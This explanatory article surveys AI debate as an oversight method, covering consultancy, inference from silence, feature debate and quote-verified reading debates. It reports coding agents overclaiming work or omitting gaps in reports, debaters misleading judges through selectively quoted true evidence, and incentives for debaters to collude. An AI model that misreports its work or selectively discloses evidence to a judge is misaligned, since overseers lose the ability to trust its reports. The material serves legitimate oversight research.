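# Withheld and undisclosed evidence in AI debate oversight

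## Debate as oversight, and the ways evidence can be missing

In AI safety research, debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who decides the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that a person cannot judge unaided. The wider problem of supervising systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors is called scalable oversight.

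A judge in a debate often sees only what the debaters choose to show. A debater may rely on evidence it never produces, produce only the part that helps its case, or not mention the evidence at all. What the judge should conclude depends heavily on whether someone is withholding the missing evidence or nobody has it, which the judge usually cannot observe.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

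1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and his co-authors give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of dispute down to a point that the judge can settle, without listing everything that bears on the choice. This keeps the debate short even when the full case for an answer would be enormous.

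*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example of training through debate. It uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. A model solves a mathematics problem, the same model in a second role attacks the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solver is right. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training pushes the model towards whatever wins votes. After training, users can take the solver's answer without staging a debate.

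Debate is meant to address a weakness in the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human raters approve of. When raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, the model learns to sound true. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, but if a second AI points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a person can check those lines quickly. The judge in a debate only has to recognise a flaw that a debater has found, which is easier than finding it.

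All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' explicit claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. If so, honesty is the winning strategy, and training should produce it. They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations can settle problems in the class NP when given a single answer and its supporting proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. They call this only an analogy and treat the claim about lying as an empirical question.

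Later evidence that debate helps judges is fairly good for humans and patchy for AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments outside their expertise, and reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. In mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained without a critic soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge could tell right from wrong solutions for much longer. But the researchers had to cap the critic's word count, because an unlimited critic won nearly every debate through length alone.

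Human judges have weak spots of their own. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles, after rewriting one side's speeches with devices such as jargon, padding and logical fallacies. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, though the facts of the story stayed the same. (The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure describes tactics picked to work.)

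### Consultancy, the version without an opponent

To find out what the opponent contributes to a debate, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as that comparison. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge may ask questions. The consultant's answer is assigned at random, so it is wrong half of the time. The paper describes consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one expert who may be working to mislead them. Consultants were given twice the length limits of debaters, so that a judge got the same amount of argument per round as in a debate.

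Everyday use of AI resembles consultancy more than debate, since a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). Carro and colleagues found no benefit from consultancy, as their judges' accuracy went from 51.3% before it to 48.8% after. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the mistakes judges made with human consultants to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Without a second expert, a judge may never learn that there was a better passage to look at.

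Consultancy performs poorly partly because the setup makes the consultant lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used "open" consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it actually gave. On coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, debate beat this fairer baseline for three of five pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

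Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy has been clearest in experiments that hide decisive evidence from the judge, and that it weakens when the judge can read the source. So some of the gain comes from an opponent revealing evidence. Researchers hide evidence on purpose because they have few systems that outthink people across the board. They instead give the debaters information that the judge lacks, which Irving and colleagues describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Shah and colleagues caution that this leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas a real gap between people and advanced AI would probably also include reasoning and persuasiveness.

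Debate can help a judge with hidden evidence only under two conditions, both of which appear in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018). First, whatever a debater reveals must be genuine. In the paper's image games, players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. Second, someone must be able to reveal the thing in dispute. If two debaters argue about how a coin landed and nobody ever uncovers the coin, their argument is useless to the judge.

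### Six ways a test log can be missing

Suppose that a coding agent has written a patch for a payments service, and the question is whether the patch fixes the fault. Alice argues that it does and cites a test log, the record that a program writes as it runs its tests. Bob argues that it does not. The judge has run nothing. If no complete log ever reaches the judge, the reason could be any of these:

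| The log is | What has happened | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | Alice has the log, says that every test passed, and never shows it | Alice's word |
| unmentioned | Alice has a log with failures in it and does not bring it up | nothing |
| excerpted | Alice shows forty lines of passing tests and leaves out the twenty that failed | forty genuine lines |
| destroyed | The tests ran, and somebody later deleted the record | Alice's word, perhaps with an explanation |
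| confidential | Alice has the log, but it contains customers' card details and a rule forbids showing it | Alice's word, with a reason |
| nonexistent | Nobody ran the tests, and nobody could: the fault appears only under a load that no test machine can produce | Alice's word, or nothing |

Most of these cases look nearly the same to the judge, who sees no log and at most a sentence about one. The excerpt differs because it shows the judge true evidence. It may also be the most misleading case, since forty passing lines look just like a complete log of forty tests. Showing true evidence that helps one's case and leaving out true evidence that hurts it is called selective disclosure. A log that Alice says exists and relies on, but does not show, is called unrevealed evidence.

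What Bob can do varies a good deal more. If Alice leaves out the failures, and Bob has the same files, he can show them and win, which is debate working as intended. If the log is confidential, Bob may have read every line and be under the same rule as Alice. If somebody has destroyed the log, or it never existed, Bob can complain that Alice has shown nothing, but he has nothing to show either. A judge who treats every missing log as a log that Alice is hiding will be right about some of these cases and badly wrong about others. (A related trouble, the obfuscated argument, arises when both debaters know that an argument has a flaw and neither can find it.)

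The example is close to how coding agents already behave. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that agents had written about their own work in real programming sessions. In 37% of them, at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went beyond what those records established. One agent told its user that a change would ensure certain database tables existed. After restarting the server, the user got the same missing-table errors, and the agent then discovered that its code had been discarding every database command.

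Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, distinguish false claims from silence. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the record of each model's actions to see which files it had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had not opened them all. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining fifth or so it admitted it. Without the record of actions, someone reading the final report would have struggled to tell a complete review from an incomplete one that didn't mention the gap.

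### What a judge can learn from silence

An inference from silence is a change in the judge's belief caused by the fact that something was not shown. Probability theory has an exact rule for it. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, set out the version in odds, where "odds" means the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(silence if the claim is true) / P(silence if the claim is false)

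The prior odds are what the judge believed before noticing the silence, and the posterior odds are what the judge should believe afterwards. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much the judge's belief should change. If silence is less likely from a debater with a true claim than from one with a false claim, the ratio is below 1 and the judge should become more doubtful. If it is equally likely from both, the ratio is 1 and the judge learns nothing from it. Young and colleagues illustrate the second case with Bertrand Russell's teapot, a china pot orbiting the Sun that is too small to detect from Earth. We would have no evidence of the teapot whether or not it was there, so we can't infer anything about it from the lack of evidence.

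In the example of Alice's log, suppose the judge starts with a 50% belief that the patch works, which is odds of 1. A debater whose patch works has a passing log and shows it 95% of the time, so it stays silent 5% of the time. A debater whose patch does not work has no passing log to show, so it is silent 100% of the time. The likelihood ratio for silence is 0.05 / 1, so the posterior odds are 0.05 (1 to 20), and the judge's belief that the patch works drops from 50% to about 5%.

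The result changes if everything else stays the same but a real log has a 60% chance of being confidential, so that it cannot be shown. A debater with a working patch is then silent in that 60% of cases and in 5% of the other 40%, or 62% in total. The posterior odds are 0.62, and the judge's belief falls only to about 38%.

Alice behaves identically in both calculations. How much her silence counts against the patch depends on whether she could have shown the log if she had it, and even small doubts about that matter. A 10% chance that the log was confidential raises the judge's final belief from 5% to 13%. The result also depends on the judge's initial confidence in the patch. A judge who started at 90% would end at 31% in the first calculation and 85% in the second.

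Announcing that the log is confidential does not help Alice much, because a debater with a broken patch can say the same thing. If a debater with a broken patch always says it, and one with a working patch says it only when it is true (60% of the time), the posterior odds that the patch works are 0.6. The judge then ends at 37.5%, about where silence alone had led. Independent confirmation that the rule covers every log from this service, good or bad, would help. Silence would then be certain whether or not the patch worked, and the judge should go back to 50%. Young and colleagues treat a genuine reason for not speaking as an exception of this kind, to add to the model separately with its own estimate of how constraining it is.

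The same arithmetic applies to a destroyed log, but the result depends on who destroyed it and why. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a cabin in the snow. The absence of bear tracks around it is normally evidence that no bear has come by, but if a friend staying there always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is just as likely with a bear as without one, so it isn't evidence. Similarly, if a company deletes all test logs after thirty days, a log missing for that reason isn't evidence that the test failed. But if Alice deleted this log the evening after she read it, the deletion suggests a failure, because people have more reason to delete failures than passes. In that situation, courts can apply the adverse inference, which lets a fact-finder conclude that evidence a party failed to produce would have hurt that party.

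Stephens adds a condition that applies to the unmentioned log, which is that somebody has to look. A person who never checks the snow for bear tracks learns nothing from not seeing any. A judge who never asks whether Alice has run any tests is in much the same position. Asking makes her silence informative, provided that she could have answered. No debater could have tested the patch under that load, so for the nonexistent log the ratio is 1, and a judge who marks Alice down for it is penalizing her for lacking evidence that nobody could have produced.

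People reason roughly along these lines, at least in simple cases. Young and colleagues had 325 participants read about a politician who ignored a question on whether the government's tax policy had worked. Participants drew stronger conclusions from the silence when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal. The study's model accounted for 98% of the variation in the average judgments.

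The model did less well in a second study, about a worker who would not say whether a colleague had misbehaved. When the silent worker was the colleague's enemy, participants inferred more from the silence if the worker rarely saw the colleague at work than if the worker saw him every day, the reverse of what the model predicted. The researchers suspect participants thought the worker might also fear reprisals for getting a colleague into trouble, but they have not found a version of the model that includes such a reason and reproduces the result.

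## Games in which debaters reveal single pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate in two small games. In both, the debaters see a whole picture and the judge sees only the few pixels they reveal. A neural network judges which digit the picture shows in one game, and a person judges whether it shows a cat or a dog in the other. The pixels stand in for the evidence in a real dispute, so both debaters know all the evidence and the judge never sees most of it.

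### The digit game

The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Before any debates, the researchers trained one judge to name a digit from 6 randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it got 59.4% right. A second judge, trained on 4 pixels, got 48.2% right. The researchers didn't train the judges further alongside the debaters, because that would have required the right answers, which nobody has in a real debate.

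One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both name their digits, then take turns revealing non-black pixels until 6 (or 4) are showing. They choose which pixels to reveal but cannot alter them. The judge compares only its scores for the two named digits, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins. A search program plays both debaters. Before each move, it tries 10,000 continuations and uses the judge to determine who would win each one.

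An image counted as a win for honesty only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies about it. With 6 pixels this happened on 88.9% of images, and with 4 pixels on 85.2%. Irving and colleagues explain the gain over random pixels by saying that an image is likely to have more pixels that convincingly support the truth than a lie. So 6 pixels, half of them chosen by a liar, can be much more informative than 6 random ones.

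The result depends heavily on requiring the liar to name a digit in advance. In a second version without this requirement, the judge picks from all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks the wrong one.

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest wins, no commitment, honest debater first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
| Honest wins, no commitment, liar first | 68.4% | 81.5% |
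| Honest wins, no commitment, average | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Honest wins, liar commits, honest debater first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| Honest wins, liar commits, liar first | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| Honest wins, liar commits, average | 85.2% | 88.9% |

If the liar has declared a 6 and the image shows a 5, the honest debater needs only pixels that a 5 has and a 6 lacks. If the liar has declared nothing, the same two or three pixels must rule out all nine wrong digits, and the liar can wait to see them before arguing for whichever digit still looks possible.

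### Misleading with true pixels

In one of the example games on OpenAI's site, Alice tries to convince the judge that a picture of a 5 shows a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. Bob replies with pixels from the top right corner, where most 6s have nothing, and the judge correctly settles on 5. All the pixels Alice revealed were genuine, but she disclosed them selectively, leaving out those that pointed to a 5.

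The judge is easy to mislead in this way because it was trained on random pixels and so treats the ones it gets as a random sample. Its input shows which pixels have been revealed but not who revealed them, so it cannot detect that the debater arguing for a 6 avoided the top right corner. Because the judge infers nothing from what a debater leaves out, only Bob can correct the error.

An honest debater cannot always show the evidence that would refute a lie. When the judge saw 6 random pixels, its mistakes had no obvious pattern, but in debate the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Liars found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, where the false digit is roughly the true one with a stroke added. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 would be a black background pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules let debaters reveal only non-black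 pixels. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably caused the cluster. The honest debater knew of decisive evidence but was not allowed to show it, so a judge would have been wrong to blame that debater for failing to produce it.

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain more formally how true features mislead. They imagine pictures of boats and islands, with sea and sky equally common in both. Merlin, a program that selects parts of a picture to help a classifier called Arthur, could show only the sea from boat pictures and only the sky from island pictures. Arthur would learn to answer "boat" when shown sea and "island" when shown sky, and would be correct without seeing anything distinctive of either.

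To fix this, Wäldchen and colleagues add a second selector, Morgana, who tries to make Arthur answer wrongly. For example, she can send the sky from a picture of a boat to make Arthur say "island". Arthur does not know who sent a feature, but he may answer "Don't know!", and he learns to do so when he sees only sea or sky. Merlin then has to find a feature that only boats have. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that if Arthur does well with Merlin's features and Morgana can seldom fool him, Merlin's features must carry information about the answer. The result includes a correction for data in which misleading features are concentrated in a few pictures. The digit judge could not answer "Don't know!" and had to pick a digit however little the pixels showed.

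### Cat or dog, with one pixel each

In the second game, people play all three roles. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and talk to the judge freely, and anything they say may be a lie. They can also draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater can reveal one pixel per game, and that pixel is always genuine.

In the paper's example, Alice truthfully argues that an image shows a cat, and Bob argues that it shows a dog. Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says it is a blade of grass with the dog playing behind it. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of another, thin rectangle. To defend each lie, Bob has to make more claims about the surrounding pixels, until he makes one that is plainly false and Alice reveals the pixel that disproves it.

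Irving and colleagues argue that the one-pixel limit hardly matters in a debate over what a photograph shows, because Alice can use a pixel without revealing it, by stating its colour. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The judge can therefore come to accept hundreds of pixels without seeing any of them.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives a sample game that ends without either side revealing anything. Red says the picture shows a dog's long, floppy ear. Blue marks off part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed one. Red replies that the cat's head would then be where there is only brick, so Blue claims the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red points out that there would then be an edge in a certain rectangle, which is all one colour, and Blue resigns.

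There is little evidence that honesty wins this game. Irving and colleagues played it only informally, and found that the honest debater usually won. To be fair to the liar, they generally limited how fast the judge could ask for information, since people find it hard to invent a detailed and consistent picture. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises the same worry. A human liar would struggle if the judge asked each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, but an AI liar might not. Honest players could therefore have won partly because people are slow to invent lies.

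### When an unspent pixel is an admission

The odds rule for silence shows why Bob's not revealing a pixel is strong evidence for Alice's claim about it. Suppose the judge gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, Bob stays silent, because revealing the pixel would only confirm it. If it is false, suppose he reveals the pixel 95% of the time and overlooks it the other 5%. His silence then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 / 0.05 = 20, raising the judge's belief to about 95%.

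For this to work, Bob must know what the pixel is, be able to reveal it, be unable to fake it, and gain by revealing it. Suppose first that he has seen only a random half of the picture. If Alice's claim is false, he now stays silent whenever the pixel is in the half he missed, and 5% of the time otherwise, or 52.5% in all. The judge's belief then reaches only about 66%. If Bob has seen none of the picture, it stays at 50%. (Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, which would help it discover a lie but not necessarily refute one.)

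Bob may also know that Alice is lying and be unable to show it. If he has already used his one pixel on something that did not settle the debate, Alice can say what she likes about the others. He will then be silent whether or not she is lying, so the judge should stay at 50%. Bob is also unable to respond when Alice has the last turn. Kovařík and Carey (2019) observe in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that a debater who knows the opponent cannot respond can make much bolder claims. A judge who counts Bob's silence after Alice's closing statement as an admission lets the last speaker lie without penalty.

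If Bob could fake the pixel, he would never need to stay silent, because he could "reveal" a red pixel whether or not Alice's green one was real. A sensible judge would then ignore revealed pixels, and Bob would lose his only means of refuting a lie. Debates that don't involve pictures can also guarantee that revealed evidence is real. In debates about a written passage, for example, software can check that a quotation is genuine.

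Whether Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies depends on how the designers score the game. If only one debater can win, he gains when she loses. But Kovařík and Carey warn that if both debaters earn a reward when both answers look good, each has a reason to overlook the other's lies. Silence can then be just as likely after a false claim as after a true one. Bob's incentive also depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose once the opponent has shown one of its arguments to be misleading, even if its other arguments still stand. They expect some judges to find this rule unintuitive and to keep believing a persuasive point after a weaker one has been refuted. With such a judge, Bob might let a small lie pass and save his pixel for something more damaging, so his silence would be weak evidence that Alice's claim was true.

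Even when every condition holds, Bob's choice not to reveal a pixel amounts to admitting only what that pixel could have disproved. Kovařík and Carey imagine one debater calling a brown patch a dog's ear while the other calls it a collar on a white cat. Both agree that the patch is brown, so revealing a brown pixel would help neither of them, and the judge can't treat a debater's choice not to reveal one as agreement that the patch is an ear.

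### The coin that nobody uncovers

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* returns to Irving and colleagues' example of the coin that is never revealed, but lets both debaters see the coin. Both know how it landed and have an incentive to expose a lie, so the only obstacle is that they can't show the judge any evidence. Alice says heads and Bob says tails, and they would say the same however the coin had landed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge is left with 50%.

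The debate would be easy to judge if Bob could uncover the coin at any time, because the judge should believe Alice if he did not. But from the transcript alone, the judge cannot distinguish evidence that the debaters hold and can't reveal from evidence that neither of them has. The exchange could be word for word the same whether both had seen the coin and could not show it or neither had ever seen it. To infer anything from a debater's silence, the judge needs outside information about who could have uncovered the coin.

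Irving and colleagues propose that when a debate can't settle a question, judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. Alice might say that nothing either side can show will decide how a coin landed, and Bob could defeat her by showing something that does. Irving and colleagues warn that if judges reward such admissions too much, arguing that nobody can know anything could become the best strategy, which would make debate useless. They also note that designers can see when debaters admit ignorance too often, but may not see when a debater should have admitted it and didn't.

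### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey turned the digit game into a mathematical model called feature debate. A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, like the pixels of an image. Each question is about the value of some function f of those features, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know all the features. Each gives an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They reveal only true values, on the assumption that the opponent would point out a false one and the judge could check it and penalize the liar.

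The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is, and updates them correctly on the features it sees. Its final belief, written f̂, is the average value of f across the worlds that remain possible. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first debater scores

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second scores the negative of that. So a debater wins by having answered closer to where the judge ends up, whether or not the judge ends up near the truth.

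If the answer depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on N + 1 features, this guarantee fails. The error can be as large as 1, the maximum, and for some questions it averages one half.

In one of their examples, the question is whether every feature in a certain set equals 1. Suppose the features are the results of ten tests on a software patch, the judge thinks each test was equally likely to pass or fail, and each debater may show three results. All ten tests passed, but the judge initially puts the probability of that at 1 in 1,024. Alice shows three passes, which raises it to 1 in 128. Bob shows three irrelevant facts, so the judge's estimate stays at about 0.8%, when the true answer is 100%. Both debaters could foresee this, so the best answer for either of them to give at the start was 0.8%.

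The problem arises partly because Kovařík and Carey assume, in a footnote, that the judge ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal. Such a judge infers nothing from a debater's silence. A judge who considered that choice would notice that Bob knew all ten results and could have won by showing a single failure. Since he showed none, the judge should be 100% confident that there were no failures. But this inference works only if Bob had all ten results. If he had seen only the three that Alice showed, the judge could infer nothing from his silence, and 1 in 128 would be the right answer.

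The judge cannot always learn from what a debater withholds. Suppose the judge asks instead whether an odd number of the ten tests passed. Odd and even remain equally likely as long as any result is missing, and the debaters can show at most six, so the judge stays at 50%. The judge can infer nothing from Bob's silence, because he never had a result that would have won him the debate. The problem is worse in a related version, where the judge expects nearly all features to be 0 and they keep turning out to be 1. Each reveal makes the judge switch from confidence in one answer to confidence in the opposite one, so whoever speaks last wins.

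A dishonest debater can also waste the honest debater's turns. In the model, it reveals a true feature that looks like a fatal problem, though another true feature fixes it. The problem is so improbable that the chance of it had no effect on the judge's belief beforehand. The fix is just as improbable, so the judge's belief in the true answer drops to 0 until the honest debater spends a turn revealing the fix. Kovařík and Carey show that a question can contain many such pairs of problem and fix, or problems that each take several turns to explain away. The judge's patience may run out before the honest debater gets back to the main point.

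They suggest swapping the order of the debaters to see how much the result changes. If it changes a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The digit game fits this heuristic well. Without commitment, moving second gave the honest debater an advantage of about 17 percentage points with 4 pixels and 14 with 6. When the liar had to commit, the advantage was only about 3 points in either case, and the honest debater won far more often.

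The order in which debaters reveal features doesn't matter when each feature is independent evidence for or against a claim. Each piece then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and both debaters do best by showing their strongest pieces. The judge's error depends on the net weight of the evidence they leave out. If Alice has ten pieces that each double the odds and Bob has two that each halve them, all the evidence together favours Alice by 256 to 1. With only two turns each, Alice can't show her other eight pieces, so the judge ends at even odds even though neither debater has improperly hidden anything.

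Kovařík and Carey also prove, more encouragingly, that the judge can get close to the truth without seeing everything if later features matter less and less, so that what remains unseen can have little effect. If f can vary by at most L, the first feature can account for up to half of that, the second for up to a quarter, and so on. Debaters reveal one binary digit of one feature at a time. After N turns each, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, so 16 turns each bring it down to at most L/16.

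### Claims instead of features

Debaters in feature debate can reveal a feature, but they cannot make a broad claim and challenge the opponent to disprove it. Such claims are why the judge in the cat-or-dog game needed to see so little of the image. Kovařík and Carey say these claims seem critical to the success of debate, because each one commits the debater to an account that later facts may contradict.

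In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how much debaters' claims can reduce what the judge has to read. They represent the question as a circuit, a network of simple logical steps called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the whole computation or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to identify the gate and 3 more to check it.

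Suppose the question is whether a thousand features all equal 1, and they do. In feature debate, the honest debater would need a thousand turns to reveal them all. In the circuit version, a liar who says "no" must write down a chain of 999 gates ending in 0, and some gate in that chain must have two inputs of 1 and an output of 0. The honest debater points to that gate, and the judge settles the question by reading about 13 bits.

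If Bob points to nothing, the judge accepts Alice's entire computation, so by staying silent Bob now concedes 999 claims instead of one pixel. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the faulty gate, and that the judge can read any input the gate uses. If the judge can't see that input, as with a coin under somebody's hand, Bob can point to the faulty gate and the judge still cannot tell who is lying.

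## Reading-passage debates with verified quotations

Players of the digit game could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. Later experiments give the judge the same protection with written text. Two debaters read a long story that the judge has not read and argue for different answers to a question about it. They can quote from the story, and software marks each quotation that matches the text. The judge sees only the arguments and the quotations.

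Most of these experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset built on long texts. Michael and colleagues used its old science-fiction stories, which average 27,700 characters, so that judges could rarely guess an answer from what they already knew. They kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two could settle. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of verified quotations. In an average debate, the judge saw only 3.5% of the story.

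### What the mark proves

Without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason its results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence. In its tests, AI judges became less accurate when AI debaters could argue but not quote, and they were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The arguments evidently helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

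The mark proves only that the quoted words are in the story. In one of Michael and colleagues' debates, the question was why a character called Starre could claim an asteroid. One debater quoted Starre explaining that, by common law, small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The opponent replied that Starre had a reason to lie. The objection was fair because software cannot check whether a character is telling the truth. The judge asked for evidence of the lie, received none, and ended with 99% on the first debater's answer, which was correct.

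The mark also does not show the text immediately before or after the quotation. A debater can still disclose evidence selectively, and verification may make this more effective because the judge has good reason to trust the quotation.

### A true quotation and the line after it

One exchange from Michael and colleagues' experiment shows both the problem and the remedy. In the story "Stalemate in Space", Evelyn comes before Perat, a powerful official who can read minds. The judge had to decide what their relationship was like. Debater A wrongly argued that Perat manipulated Evelyn after probing her true consciousness. Debater B argued that Perat trusted her because she had fooled him.

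A quoted a genuine line in which Perat watches Evelyn dance and never takes "his probe from her mind". The line seems to show that Perat knew everything she was thinking. After the first round, the judge gave A's answer a 65% probability.

B replied with the words that come almost directly afterwards: "it was not too difficult to elude the probe". A had also quoted a passage in which Perat's probe examined some "artificial memories". B continued that quotation too, which showed that the memories were a false past Evelyn had prepared for him. The judge wrote that B's case made more sense with more context, and moved to 75% for B.

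B didn't need A to admit anything or hand anything over. Both had the whole story, so the missing line was available to the one person with a reason to show it. (Courts handle partial quotation through the rule of completeness, which lets the other side bring in the rest of a document.)

B lost after the two debaters argued about who had shot another character. B lied about it, and A exposed the lie. The judge finished at 99% for the wrong answer, although B's evidence about the probe was unchanged. Irving and his co-authors' rule that a debater loses for making one misleading argument would have produced the same wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues chose not to impose this rule because honest debaters make mistakes and judges can't always tell whether someone has lied. Their judges usually punished obvious lies anyway.

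### When nobody else can quote the next line

In consultancy, the judge has to find the missing line without help. Michael and colleagues ran both formats on the question of why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sold arms to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer, that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, has strong support in the text because Pashkov tells them that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States".

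In the debate, the honest debater quoted a report of the Cubans' arrest and their complaint that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. After the first round, the judge still leaned 70% towards the wrong answer. The honest debater later quoted the passage where Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge ended at 99% for the right answer.

In the consultancy, a single expert argued for the wrong answer over eleven turns. The judge told the consultant to stop using unverified quotations and asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. When the judge also asked what a debater on the other side would cite, the consultant quoted the report of the arrest but ended the quotation just before the complaint about being framed, and called the other answer a "tough sell". The planted invoice never came up. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, noting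 that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

A suspicion like that is hard to act on. Khan and colleagues describe the difficulty after reading every case in which their human judges went wrong. When a judge asks a consultant for contrary evidence and gets none, the consultant may be honest and have none to give, or may be dishonest and hiding it. The reply is the same either way. Participants in Michael and colleagues' feedback sessions recommended that dishonest consultants give this same reply and say that the story contains nothing for the other side.

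Under the odds rule, a judge learns nothing from a consultant's claim that the story contains no contrary line if honest and dishonest consultants are equally likely to make it. A judge who was 50% confident that no such line exists should stay at 50%. Now suppose an opponent has read the story and would find and quote a decisive contrary line 80% of the time if there were one. The opponent would then fail to quote one 20% of the time if it exists and 100% of the time if it doesn't. The opponent's silence therefore multiplies the odds that no such line exists by 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the judge should go from 50% to about 83%.

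Michael and colleagues suggest that judges in their debates made a similar inference. Human consultants used more of their 500-character quotation allowance per round than debaters did (402 characters against 362), yet judges learned much less from them. In the researchers' explanation, debaters can leave more unproved because a claim gains credibility when an opponent fails to refute it. Consultants have no opponent, so their claims can't gain credibility this way.

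### Asking for a particular gap

Verified quotations in Michael and colleagues' interface carry numbers showing where in the story they begin and end. A careful judge can sometimes use these numbers to see which parts of the story nobody has quoted, which is better than only asking whether there is anything else.

In a consultancy on the story "Muck Man", the question was what people mainly gain by becoming "changelings", humans medically altered for life on other planets. The consultant argued that the answer was superhuman powers and quoted a phrase about the "advantages of changeling bodies". The judge noticed a gap of about twenty words after that phrase and asked for them. The consultant supplied only the beginning and end of the missing text. The judge insisted on the complete text, and on the eighth turn the consultant supplied the rest, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling".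 The judge's confidence in the right answer, which concerned labour and shorter prison sentences, rose from 35% before the first request to 60% after the partial reply and 90% after the full one.

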